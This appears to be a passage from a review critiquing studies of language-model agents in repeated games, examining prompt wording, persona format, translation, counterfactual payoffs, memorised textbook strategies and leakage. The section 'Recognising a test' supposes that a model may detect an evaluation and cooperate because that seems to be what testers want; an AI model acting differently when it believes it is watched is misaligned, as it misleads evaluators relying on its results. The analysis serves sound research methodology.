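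Moral language raised gpt-5.2's cooperation rate by 19.3 points, so the rate under the standard instructions can't have been above 80.7 per cent. Yet in the persona experiment, gpt-5.2 cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time with the paragraph. Either the persona experiment used different instructions, or two batches with nominally the same prompt differed by more than 17 points. If the batches differed for no known reason, the effect of moral language would be little larger than the unexplained variation between them.

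A third version of the instructions described cooperation as "safer but vulnerable" and defection as riskier. This misdescribes the payoffs, since cooperating can earn nothing while defecting always earns at least 1 point. Compared with the standard instructions, this version changed the cooperation rate by less than 8 percentage points in every model.

The way the prompt presented past rounds mattered less. Ye and colleagues showed the history as a table or in sentences, with or without summary statistics such as each player's cooperation rate. These changes moved gpt-5.2's self-play cooperation rate by at most 6 points. The largest difference in any model was 14 points, in gemini-2.5-flash, and it was not statistically significant.

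### Whether a list means the same as a paragraph

The three personas differ in more than layout, although Ye and colleagues treat them as equivalent in meaning and most people would probably see little difference. The paragraph version describes someone focused on long-term payoff and ends with the words "while staying competitive". The list version turns the description into four commands of equal rank, the last of which is "Stay strategic and competitive". Competitiveness reads like a side condition in the paragraph but could pass for a separate goal in the list. A player whose goal is to finish ahead of its partner should always defect, even if both end up with fewer points.

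The table uses almost the same words as the list but labels long-term payoff as the goal and competitiveness as a style. These labels restore an order of importance, which may be why gpt-5.2 and claude-haiku-4-5 cooperated far more in self-play with the table than with the list. This can't explain the result for gemini-2.5-flash, whose cooperation fell by about 36 points with both formats. That model may have reacted to the words the two formats share, or to the absence of ordinary sentences.

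A cleaner experiment would keep the paragraph's exact words and only split them into bullet points. If cooperation still collapsed, the layout would be responsible. Researchers could also have people play with each version to see whether they take the texts to mean the same thing. Until someone runs these tests, the 75-point drop is strong evidence that gpt-5.2's cooperation depends on how the persona is written, but weaker evidence that it depends on formatting alone.

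Scoring could also explain part of the drop, because the software recorded a defection whenever it could not read an answer after one retry.

### Four verdicts on a claim

Ye and colleagues propose a checklist for such tests, called TRAILS, or Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations. It separates changes in how the prompt represents a simulation from changes in the simulation's design. Representation covers five kinds of change:

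- the format of the text
- the order and authority of the instructions
- wording and labels
- the presentation of history and context
- the sequence in which interactions begin and proceed

Design covers eight more, including the model, the content of the personas, the length of memory, the rules for who interacts with whom, and the size of the population.

No study can test all of these, so Ye and colleagues advise researchers to start with the changes most likely to affect their particular claim. For a claim that cooperation is a stable strategic outcome, they would test persona format and game framing before memory format. They also recommend testing several model families before generalizing to all language models.

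Before looking at the results, the researcher states the claim and decides how much change it can tolerate. They also decide whether each tested feature is "context-relevant", meaning that it has a counterpart in the human behaviour or social theory under study. The audit then ends in one of four verdicts. A claim is robust if it survives the tested changes, scope-limited if it holds only under some context-relevant conditions, and implementation-sensitive if it depends on a choice that should not matter, such as whether the prompt uses bullet points. If the evidence can't settle the question, the verdict is inconclusive.

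By this standard, Ye and colleagues classify the claim that gpt-5.2 cooperates stably as implementation-sensitive, because changing the persona format alone can reverse it. They treat moral framing as context-relevant, so anyone making a claim about cooperation should say which framing produced it. They withhold judgement on memory format until someone states how large a change would count against the claim.

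The conclusion therefore depends on both the data and a judgement about relevance. If the list gives the agent a different goal, the experiment has changed the agent's specification, and the same 75-point drop would limit the claim's scope instead of revealing a formatting artefact. If researchers have to justify relevance in advance, readers can at least see this judgement.

A claim that passes one robustness test may also fail a later one. Ye and colleagues ran a second simulation, in which 100 agents with fixed opinions interacted on a social network. In the May paper, showing gpt-5.2 agents more posts significantly changed how much they interacted with like-minded agents, but making them active more often did not. In the October study, which made the same two changes, only making agents active more often had a significant effect. Ye and colleagues had already warned in May that finding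 no significant change does not prove robustness.

### Role descriptions against payoffs

Many simulations give agents social roles, and a role can suggest a different choice from the one the payoffs favour. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) tests this conflict in a game with four roles. An industrialist chooses whether to pollute, a government whether to regulate, an activist whether to campaign, and a citizen whether to buy cheap or green products. All four choose once, without seeing the others' choices.

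The researchers wrote 53 scenarios. In 41 of them, everyone taking the green action is a Nash equilibrium and everyone taking the opposite action is not. In the other 12, which they call Tragedy scenarios, the reverse is true. The researchers either included or left out a description of each role's motives, and either showed the payoffs for all 16 outcomes or left the agents to infer them from a story. Each model played every scenario five times in each of the four resulting conditions.

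When the agents had role descriptions, almost no run reached the Tragedy equilibrium, even if the agents could see every payoff. Removing the descriptions but keeping the payoffs hidden did not change this. The table gives the percentage of runs without role descriptions that ended in a Nash equilibrium.

| Model | Green scenarios, payoffs hidden | Green scenarios, payoffs shown | Tragedy scenarios, payoffs shown |
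|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6 | 52.7 | 65 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 96.1 | 16.6 | 90 |
| Mistral-7B | 98.0 | 50.2 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.6 | 93.2 | 0 |

Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that role descriptions suppress payoff-aligned behaviour, and that the two Qwen models recover it when the descriptions are removed and the payoffs are visible. The results from the Tragedy scenarios support this, but those from the green scenarios don't. If Qwen2.5-32B had followed the payoffs, it should have reached equilibrium often in both sets, but it did so 90 per cent of the time in the Tragedy scenarios and only 16.6 per cent in the green ones. This looks more like a general shift towards self-interested actions, which the instructions may have encouraged by telling agents without a role description to act strategically.

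The measure also exaggerates changes in individual behaviour, because it requires a particular combination of all four agents' choices. If each agent independently takes the green action 64 per cent of the time, all four do so in only about 17 per cent of runs. A single activist who always campaigns keeps a model's score in the Tragedy scenarios at zero. Agents kept their role titles even without the descriptions, so an "Activist" still had a reason to campaign.

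A small wording effect is weak evidence that a model is reasoning, because a model with a fixed preference would also show one. Llama-3.1-8B changed little across the four conditions, but it also never reached the Tragedy equilibrium when the payoffs favoured it, as we would expect if it had a fixed preference for green actions. A study that varied only the prompt would have made it look dependable. Deepseek-v3.2's cooperation hardly changed when Ye and colleagues turned the persona into a list, which is weak evidence of reasoning for the same reason.

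A role description may also change what the agent is trying to achieve. An activist who cares more about the environment than about points should campaign whatever the payoffs are. The experiment therefore does not show whether the agents reasoned about how to fulfil their roles.

Manoranjan and Gaikwad also tried seven versions of the role descriptions. Each scenario produced an average of 2.2 to 2.4 different outcomes across the versions, depending on the model, and some scenarios produced five. Some versions did more than reword the role, because they changed how much priority the agent should give to payoffs. Chance may also account for some of the variety, and repeated runs of a single version would show how much.

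### The same game in five languages

Translating a prompt changes every word but is meant to preserve its meaning. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma in English, French, Arabic, Mandarin Chinese and Vietnamese. Native speakers translated the prompts, and the researchers checked the translations by translating them back. The payoffs were penalties to minimise, and the actions had the neutral names Option A and Option B. The researchers also varied the size of the penalties and whether each agent had a cooperative or selfish personality, across 1,800 games in total.

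Huynh and colleagues trained a classifier on artificial games to recognise four strategies from a player's moves: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat (copy the partner's last move) and win-stay, lose-shift (repeat a move that went well and change one that went badly). They kept the 81 per cent of players they could classify with high confidence. The table gives the percentage share of each strategy by language.

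| Strategy | Arabic | Chinese | Vietnamese | English | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 32 | 32 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Always defect | 30 | 28 | 25 | 22 | 24 |
| Tit-for-tat | 20 | 18 | 23 | 23 | 19 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 18 | 22 | 24 | 27 | 29 |

In Arabic and Chinese, about 60 per cent of agents followed a strategy that ignores the partner, compared with 50 to 53 per cent in the other languages. Arabic had the most unconditional defectors, and Arabic and Chinese had the most unconditional cooperators. So the languages differed mainly in how often agents responded to their partners, which an average cooperation rate could hide.

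Huynh and colleagues suggest that language influences strategy about as much as the choice of model does. This holds for some strategies. The share of win-stay, lose-shift varied by 11 points between languages and only about 4 between models. But unconditional cooperation varied by 4 points between languages and 10 between models.

These differences are also uncertain. If each game counts as one observation, there are roughly 290 observations per language, and the 8-point gap in unconditional defection between Arabic and English is a little over twice its standard error. That gap is also the largest of ten possible comparisons between languages for that strategy, so a gap this size is more likely to arise by chance than it would be in a single comparison.

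Ten rounds are also often too few to tell the strategies apart. If two players cooperate throughout, each could be cooperating unconditionally or playing tit-for-tat. About a quarter of the classified players fitted more than one strategy, and Huynh and colleagues counted them under each.

They call the language effect "linguistic-cultural priming", but the experiment does not isolate culture. A model might also understand the rules less well in a language that appears less often in its training text, and so respond less to its partner. Option A always meant defection, so if a model favored the first option more in one language, it would seem more willing to defect in that language. Swapping the labels in each language would test for this preference, and asking the model to work out payoffs in each language would test whether it understands the rules.

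The language differences also changed with the size of the penalties. French had the most defection-heavy mix of strategies when penalties were smallest, but its mix was nearly identical to that of English when penalties were largest.

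## Experiments that disguise or alter a game the model may know

A model can recognise the Prisoner's Dilemma in Vietnamese or in a bulleted list, because rewording doesn't change the game. If the model then plays the textbook strategy, an ordinary experiment can't show whether it worked out the moves or remembered them.

Researchers have disguised games by keeping their structure and changing whatever might identify them. If a model then plays worse, it may have depended on recognising the game, but it may also have found the disguised rules harder to follow. Researchers have also used counterfactual games, which are familiar games with payoffs or action names altered so that the remembered answer no longer fits. A model that still gives the old answer is not using the new payoffs.

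*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) tests models on two-player games defined completely by a table of payoffs. In one regime it describes, models are perfectly accurate on textbook games but much less accurate on newly generated ones, and worked examples in the prompt hurt their performance. Models trained further on new games did better. Their answers barely changed when every payoff rose by the same amount, and when the actions were reordered, their answers changed to match. So models can learn to calculate, but a good score on a famous game is poor evidence that a model has learned to do so.

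### Swapping the names of cooperation and defection

Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, gave the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma to GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo, two models from 2024. The payoffs were years in prison, so lower numbers are better. Ong compared a standard set of payoffs with a "flipped" one:

| | Standard | Flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 year each | 3 years each |
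| Both defect | 3 years each | 1 year each |
| One cooperates, one defects | Cooperator 5, defector 0 | Cooperator 0, defector 5 |

The flipped game is the original with the action names swapped, although Ong presents it as a change of rewards. In the flipped version, a player who picks "cooperate" serves less time whatever the partner does (3 years instead of 5, or 0 instead of 1). But both players serve less time if both pick "defect" than if both pick "cooperate", so "defect" is the cooperative action. A model that follows the payoffs should choose "defect" in the flipped version as often as it chooses "cooperate" in the original.

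Ong used three wordings. The first told the model that it was playing an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. The second called it only "a game" but kept the prisoners and the words "cooperate" and "defect". The third was neutral, with players who lose dollars and choose X or Y. Ong ran each prompt 20 times, with or without an instruction to reason first, and recorded only the opening move. The table converts Ong's defect rates into cooperation rates according to the payoffs. Each cell gives the percentage for the standard version, then for the flipped one.

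| Model | Game named | Game not named | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with reasoning | 100 → 0 | 100 → 35 | 95 → 100 |
| GPT-4o, without reasoning | 100 → 0 | 100 → 70 | 75 → 70 |
| Mistral-Nemo, with reasoning | 100 → 0 | 90 → 15 | 89 → 75 |
| Mistral-Nemo, without reasoning | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 90 |

When the prompt named the game, both models chose the word "cooperate" every time, in both the standard and flipped versions. A selfish player who ignored later rounds would choose it in the flipped version but defect in the standard one. No single attitude to the payoffs explains both results. The samples of the models' written reasoning suggest that they relied on memory, since both cite tit-for-tat, which opens with cooperation, and neither checks whether "cooperate" still labels the cooperative action.

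With neutral wording, the cooperation rates were similar in the two versions, and GPT-4o with reasoning cooperated almost every time. This shows that the models could find the cooperative action from the payoffs, but not that they considered future rounds. In the flipped version, GPT-4o wrote that it would test cooperation by choosing Y, so it may have recognised the dilemma and followed the textbook advice to open by cooperating, using the right letter. Mistral-Nemo wrote that it is best to play randomly and avoid predictable patterns. Ong counts this as free of presumptions, but it is standard advice for games such as rock-paper-scissors and may have been recalled from a different game.

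The neutral version also changed more than the action names. Prison years became dollars, prisoners became players, and the "game" became a "competition", so any of these edits could have contributed. The order of the rules is another possible cause. In every version, the first rule describes the outcome when both players take the cooperative action. A model that picked the action in the first rule would score 100 per cent with both sets of payoffs. Shuffling the rules would have tested whether the models were doing this.

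None of Ong's prompts changes the incentives, so the experiment covers only the wording half of the two-sided test. The effect of wording is about as large as it can be. When GPT-4o uses reasoning, its cooperation differs between the standard and flipped versions by 100 points if the prompt names the game and by 5 if the wording is neutral.

### Why reasoning made recall worse

When the names no longer fit, reasoning seems to have hurt GPT-4o if the game was easy to recognise and helped if it was not. In the middle condition, where the prompt didn't name the game, GPT-4o cooperated in 70 per cent of flipped runs without reasoning and 35 per cent with it. With 20 runs each, that is 14 against 7 (z ≈ 2.2). Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better, gives a probability of about 6 per cent that a gap at least this large would arise by chance. With the neutral wording, the rates were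 70 per cent without reasoning and 100 per cent with it.

A model's output depends on the text it has already written as well as on the prompt. When GPT-4o had room to write, it identified the game as a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the rest of its answer could then follow the textbook account. It correctly copied the prompt's outcomes of 3 years each if both players cooperated and 1 year each if both defected. If only one defected, it gave the textbook outcomes instead of the prompt's, with the defector going free and the cooperator serving 5 years.

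Ong attributes the choice of "cooperate" to this error, but the payoffs as GPT-4o wrote them favour "defect", so a model acting on them would have defected. A defector would serve 0 years instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 year instead of 5 against another defector, and both players would do better if both defected than if both cooperated. The remembered advice to open with cooperation is a likelier cause, which also affects how far we can trust written reasoning to explain a choice.

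The instruction to reason may have contributed too. It asked the model to use "Theory of Mind" (working out what others think) and to plan ahead, and either phrase could have steered it toward reciprocity. A plain request to think step by step would separate the effect of writing out reasoning from that of these hints. Ong also notes that the study left out models trained specifically to reason, so the result may not apply to them.

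Recognising a game does not always explain why a model plays it badly. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) investigates why models make mistakes in simple games such as noughts and crosses and Nim, in which players take turns removing objects from piles. Each model played 100 games under each version of the rules, including disguised versions with the same structure. Models often named the original game when it was mildly disguised and seldom when it was heavily disguised, but the quality of their play hardly changed. If faulty memory had caused the mistakes, play should have changed once the models stopped recognising the game. Some models may have recognised it without naming it, but the paper's conclusion that the errors arose during reasoning is reasonable.

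In those games, a player can find the correct move by looking ahead, and no word has the moral connotations of "cooperate". So a model can rely on memory in Ong's game and not in Nim.

### New names, new payoffs, or both

Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the action names of a Prisoner's Dilemma, its payoffs, or both with those of the Stag Hunt. When the names change, "Stag" replaces "Cooperate" and "Hare" replaces "Defect". The table lists the reward R, temptation T, punishment P and sucker's payoff S.

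| Version | Action names | R | T | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Cooperate, Defect | 4 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Label | Stag, Hare | 4 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Payoff | Cooperate, Defect | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Joint | Stag, Hare | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The payoff change only swaps the 4 and the 6, which removes the temptation to defect against a cooperator. If a player expects the partner to cooperate with probability q, cooperating now earns an average of 6q + (1 − q) = 1 + 5q, and defecting earns 4q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 2q. Cooperating is better when q is above one third. Georgousis and colleagues describe stag (cooperating) as the risky choice, but a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to choose either option can expect 3.5 points on average from stag and 3 from hare (defecting).

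The models played 16 rounds against copies of themselves and against scripted opponents, with a prompt to maximise their points. Two copies that always cooperate earn 64 points each under the original payoffs and 96 under the new Stag Hunt payoffs, while two that always defect earn 32 under both. The published results for the label and joint versions appear to be swapped, because those printed for the label version show pairs that always cooperate earning 96 points, which is possible only with the Stag Hunt payoffs. The table below corrects for this and shows average points per player when two copies with the plainest prompt played each other. "Thinking" is a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers.

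| Model | Original | Label | Payoff | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 64 | 64 | 96 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, with or without thinking | 64 | 64 | 96 | 96 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64 | 64 | 96 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.4 | 40.8 | 84.4 | 71.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 32.0 | 33.0 | 68.0 | 96.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36.8 | 32.8 | 43.8 | 46.6 |
| Mistral Large | 61.4 | 52.6 | 66.2 | 96.0 |

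Georgousis and colleagues judge that Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7 and Llama 3.3 adapted best, and treat the models' score of 96 points as a successful shift from defection to cooperation. But these models had already cooperated with their copies in every round of the original game. Their scores rose because the same behaviour now earned 6 points a round instead of 4, so their play against copies is no evidence that they noticed the new payoffs. They did respond to their partners, cooperating in only about 10 per cent of rounds with an opponent that always defected.

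Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking always defected in the original game and almost always in the label version, but cooperated much more with the Stag Hunt payoffs. The researchers call the Claude 4 models cautious and unstable, yet this pattern is the closest to what strategic reasoning predicts. It is not conclusive evidence of such reasoning, because a model that always aims for the largest number in the table would also defect in the first two versions and cooperate in the other two.

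DeepSeek R1's behavior changed little. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium in the Stag Hunt, so defecting makes sense if R1 predicted that its copy was unlikely to cooperate. R1 could also have kept applying the textbook answer to the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is to defect.

Georgousis and colleagues conclude that payoff changes reveal more than new names. A model can pass a test with new names without recalculating anything, because the best move stays the same, but new payoffs can make its remembered answer wrong. This happens only if the model's usual answer was to defect. For a model that always cooperates with its copy, the test would instead have to make cooperation less attractive.

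The joint version has a further weakness, because it is the standard Stag Hunt, which textbooks also cover. Mistral Large averaged 66.2 points when the Stag Hunt payoffs came with the names "Cooperate" and "Defect", and 96 when they came with "Stag" and "Hare". It scored higher with "Stag" and "Hare" in seven of the nine prompt pairings that did not use a majority vote over several answers. It may have coordinated better because it recognised the game, so the unfamiliar combinations of names and payoffs are the ones that test reasoning.

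### Opponents that changed with the payoffs

Results against the scripted opponents are hard to compare across versions because several of these programs choose their moves from the payoffs. The program called tit-for-tat plays the best reply to the model's last move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that is always to defect, so the program never rewards cooperation. The best reply in the Stag Hunt is to copy the model's last move, so there the program does play tit-for-tat. A model that cooperates more in the Stag Hunt may be responding to its partner, to the payoffs or to both.

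Another program plays the single-round equilibrium. The researchers count a model as having recognised the program's strategy at the round after which the model nearly always earns at least as much as its opponent. By this measure, most models recognised the strategy within four rounds in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the program always defects, but typically needed 14 rounds or more in the Stag Hunt. Georgousis and colleagues take the delay as a sign that the new incentives made the opponent harder to understand. But the models' scores cluster around 43 points, and every strategy would average the same 42.7 points if the program played this game's mixed equilibrium, hunting stag at random one time in three.

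Each pairing ran only five times, or twice where a majority vote over several answers decided each move. Claude 3.5 averaged 59.2 points against the tit-for-tat program in the payoff version, with a standard deviation of 33.6. Two runs of full cooperation and three of almost constant defection would produce these figures. The average would then be typical of none of the runs, and a different opening in one run could have moved it by about 12 points. The stated limit of 50 tokens per answer left little room for written reasoning, so the step-by-step prompts are a weak test of whether reasoning helps.

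The researchers' second game, rock-paper-scissors, involves no cooperation but gives a clearer example of a remembered answer. They tripled the stakes when paper meets rock. This makes paper more tempting, and because scissors beat paper, a player in equilibrium should choose scissors 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 20 per cent. Many models stayed close to the standard game's answer of one third each, which in the altered game loses on average to a player who always chooses paper.

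### Arguments from novelty

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) draws a conclusion more favourable to reasoning from tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. It gives three reasons for thinking that reasoning explains the models' play better than memory does: the models met situations that no earlier tournament could have contained, they played very differently from one another although they had presumably read the same literature, and their written explanations adapted to patterns in the opponent's play.

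A new sequence of moves doesn't require a new strategy, though, because tit-for-tat specifies a move after any possible history. Differences between models could come from their training, which may make one strategy easier to recall than another. The explanations are more informative when they refer to a particular opponent, but one includes the claim that the opponent's best strategy is clearly to defect because this maximises its individual score. That is the textbook argument for a single-round game, and the tournament game had many rounds. Changing the payoffs would test the paper's claim more directly than introducing new opponents.

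### The dispute over naming conventions

A public exchange about recalled games concerns the naming game, in which nobody gains by defecting. Two players each pick a word, and both earn points if the words match. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired two players at random from a population of 24 copies of a model. Each copy chose one of ten letters, gaining 100 points for a match or losing 50 for a mismatch. Its prompt contained its last five interactions and described a game with a single partner, without mentioning the population.

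With each of the four models tested, the whole population settled on one letter, and with three of them it did so within 15 population rounds. The researchers call this spontaneous because no agent had an incentive to seek agreement across the group. They report that populations favoured certain letters even when individual agents had no initial preference. When choosing between Q and M, Llama 3.1 picked M in 50.8 per cent of first choices and 56.3 per cent of third choices, and such preferences grew as agents interacted.

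Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raise two objections. The first is that the result may be an artefact of the rules. They point to a line in the simulation code that reduces an agent's list of words to the matching one after a match, and argue that this makes later matches more likely by construction. The second is data leakage, meaning that the models' training text already contained the answer. They showed 14 models the setup, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled anything in social science. Most identified a coordination game and knew that repeating a successful choice is best. Fewer, though still many, predicted that the game would converge on one choice. The agents might therefore be reproducing published results.

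*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) defends the list rule as a standard part of the naming game, but a standard rule can still produce the result. Data from the original study are stronger evidence against the objection. When Llama 3.1 had just matched on a letter, it chose the same letter about 99 per cent of the time and the other letter otherwise. A rule that left it only one letter would have made those exceptions impossible, so the model appears to have stayed with the successful letter by itself. Running the populations with and without the rule would settle whether the rule produces the result.

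Flint Ashery and colleagues have the better argument that leakage doesn't explain the population-wide result. They asked the models whether they faced one player or a population, and every answer was one player. If each pair had kept to its first successful letter, as the models recommended when asked, different pairs would have used different letters and the population would have stayed divided. An agent also can't work out from knowledge of coordination games whether Q or M should win. The favoured letters varied between models, which suggests an effect of each model's training but not a memory of published findings.

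Their other evidence rules out less. Agents that always used a rival letter could overturn an established convention if they made up a large enough share of the population, which ranged from 2 per cent in one model to 67 per cent in another. Llama 3.1 populations sometimes abandoned the weaker letter with no such agents present. These results show that the agents weren't following a fixed script regardless of what happened to them, but the models could still have been recalling how people adapt to their partners.

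Strategic reasoning isn't necessary either, because copying explains most of the behaviour and requires no theory of conventions or thought about the future. After a first success, Llama 3.1 nearly always repeated its letter, and after a first failure it switched to its partner's. In both cases it chose the letter its partner had just used. Flint Ashery and colleagues also list eight possible histories before the third choice, and in seven of them Llama 3.1 usually copied its partner's last letter.

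Barrie and Törnberg are right that agreement alone is not evidence of anything beyond remembered patterns, and that nonsense labels may not hide a game, since a model can recognise its structure. The original study replaced the letters with random strings, and its populations still developed a preferred convention. This shows that familiar letters were not the cause, but it doesn't rule out that the models recognised the structure. However, as with comprehension checks, a model that answers correctly may not have used that knowledge when choosing. Similarly, the models' statements about facing one player may not reflect what they used to choose.

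Barrie and Törnberg consider leakage close to intractable without control over the training text, and suggest that one solution is a completely new game. A counterfactual game is easier to build. An experimenter could reward agents for choosing different letters and penalise them for matching, while leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. An agent that remembered only how conventions form would keep matching its partner's letter, while one that used the payoffs would try to choose a different letter.

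The objection is stronger for social dilemmas than for the naming game, because the literature on social dilemmas recommends particular moves. Flint Ashery and colleagues concede this for the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. In informal trials in early 2024, most models gave existing research as the basis for their choices. In their reply, the researchers also argue that models in the Prisoner's Dilemma don't behave like players who know the game, who would "simply cooperate throughout". This argument is weak because textbooks also recommend defection and tit-for-tat, and a model may recall any of the three.

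### Recognising a test

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, whether or not it knows the game, and might then cooperate because that seems to be what the testers want. None of the experiments above measured this. Ong's first prompt opens by naming the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, which reveals both the game and the likely purpose, and even the neutral version reads like a laboratory exercise. A change in cooperation between the two prompts could therefore come from the model recognising the game or recognising the test.

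To check whether a model cooperates because it thinks it is being tested, an experimenter could present the game's payoffs as an ordinary task, such as two software agents sharing a computing budget, and run it with and without a notice that the task is a test. Both versions would use the same payoffs, number of rounds and partner program, and both prompts would state that the points count in the same way. If cooperation rose with the notice, the model would be responding to the test. Asking the model in a separate call whether it suspected a test would help to interpret the result.

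## Experiments that change incentives, horizon and partner

Researchers have also changed the payoffs, the horizon or the partner to see whether cooperation moves as strategic reasoning predicts.

### Multiplying every payoff

In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) multiplied the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma by 0.1, 1 or 10. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large played ten rounds in English and Vietnamese. The payoffs were penalties, so lower was better. With a multiplier of 1, two cooperators each received 2 and two defectors each received 6, while a lone defector received 0 and its partner 10.

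With minus signs in front of the penalties, T = 0, R = −2 and P = −6, and the threshold (T − R) / (T − P) is one third. Multiplying every payoff by k leaves it there, because k cancels:

(kT − kR) / (kT − kP) = (T − R) / (T − P).

Backward induction from a known last round also gives the same answer at every scale. By either argument, a self-interested player has no reason to cooperate more at one scale than at another.

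The models still responded, but in different ways. GPT-4o defected more as the penalties shrank, Mistral Large defected more as they grew, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no consistent pattern. In 2026, Huynh and colleagues tested the same models at the same three scales in five languages, and all three cooperated least at the smallest scale. Claude's cooperation rate rose by about 25 points above that scale, while Mistral Large's hardly changed. The added languages may explain some of the disagreement, but neither result is well established, because two of the three models responded differently in two similar experiments.

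The size of the payoffs can affect how often a player cooperates if that player sometimes chooses badly. In the formula for imprecise choice that Jia and colleagues use, multiplying the payoffs by 10 has the same effect as multiplying the player's precision, λ, by 10. Suppose λ is 1, and the player thinks only of the current round and expects the partner to cooperate half the time. At the normal scale, cooperating brings an average penalty of 6 and defecting an average penalty of 3. The player would cooperate 43 per cent of the time at the smallest scale, 5 per cent at the normal scale and almost never at the largest.

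An evolutionary model in the 2026 paper, in which more successful strategies spread through a population, also predicts more defection at higher stakes. The language models instead cooperated more, which Huynh and colleagues attribute to alignment training and to human-like reasoning in the training text. But a player who sometimes made mistakes and believed that cooperation earns more over ten rounds would also cooperate more reliably as the stakes rose.

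The models may also have reacted to the numerals. Points have no value outside the game, so the three versions differ only in the size of the numbers. In the 2025 experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to maximise its penalties when the prompt was in Vietnamese and the penalties were smallest. Huynh and colleagues attributed this to a misreading of the penalties' size. An experimenter could test whether numerals affect cooperation by stating the same prison sentence as 2 years or as 24 months. The stakes would be the same, so they could not explain a change in cooperation.

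### Changing what a contribution returns

The 2025 paper also includes a change that alters the incentives. Three agents each kept 10 points or put them into a pot, which the software multiplied by r and divided equally among them. Contributing 10 points returns 10r/3 to the contributor, so the contribution itself is a net loss whenever r is below 3. If all three contribute, each gains 10r − 10. A lone free-rider gains 20r/3, and if nobody contributes, nobody gains. The threshold for δ is therefore (3 − r) / (2r).

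| r | Net cost of contributing | Gain to each other player | Threshold for δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 0.86 |
| 2.0 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 0.25 |
| 2.9 | 0.3 | 9.7 | 0.02 |

Cooperation rose with the multiplier r in all three models and both languages. This is the expected direction, but many kinds of player would respond the same way. An agent that made mistakes would make more of them when they cost less, a generous agent would give more when giving did more good, and an agent with the rule "contribute when the multiplier is large" would do so without weighing the payoffs. A strictly selfish player using backward induction would contribute nothing at any of the tested values, because the agents knew that the game had ten rounds. Testing r = 3.1 would be useful, because a player would then earn more by contributing, whatever the others did.

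The persona in the prompt limited how much incentives could affect contributions. Agents with a selfish persona contributed at most about 2 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o never did. With a cooperative persona, the gap between English and Vietnamese reached 29 percentage points.

### The chance of another round

In most conditions, Huynh and colleagues found more defection in rounds nine and ten than in earlier rounds, as expected when players know when the game will end. An uncertain ending allows a more precise test, because theory predicts that behaviour should change at a specific probability of another round.

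*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* reports seven tournaments run by Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros. In six of them, 24 agents played one another in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The agents were two copies each of ten classic programs, such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger, and of two language models, one from OpenAI and one from Google. The prompt included the chance that a match would end after each round, which was 10, 25 or 75 per cent, and no match lasted more than 30 rounds. Each tournament had five phases, and strategies that scored well in one phase gained copies in the next.

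The probability of another round was therefore 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25. The threshold is 0.5, so only the shortest horizon falls below it. The table gives cooperation rates in per cent. The older models did not play at the shortest horizon.

| Model | 10% chance of ending | 25% chance of ending | 75% chance of ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63.1 | 47.3 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80.9 | 80.2 | – |
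| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.2 | 76.8 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 87.6 | 87.1 | 95.7 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperation rate fell by 8 percentage points between the two horizons above the threshold, and by another 75 when the horizon dropped below it. The changing population cannot explain the second drop. When each round has a 75 per cent chance of being the last, a match lasts 1.33 rounds on average, so about three quarters of all moves are opening moves, and the prompt for an opening move included no information about the opponent. Gemini's overall cooperation rate at this horizon was 2.2 per cent, so it must have defected on at least about 97 per cent of its opening moves.

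GPT-4o mini appears to have done the opposite of what is best in theory, and Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret its behaviour that way. But its cooperation rate could have risen without any response to the horizon. If it always opened with cooperation and sometimes retaliated later, shorter matches would raise the rate by leaving less time for retaliation. It also died out after two phases, so the 95.7 per cent rate is based on only about 120 moves.

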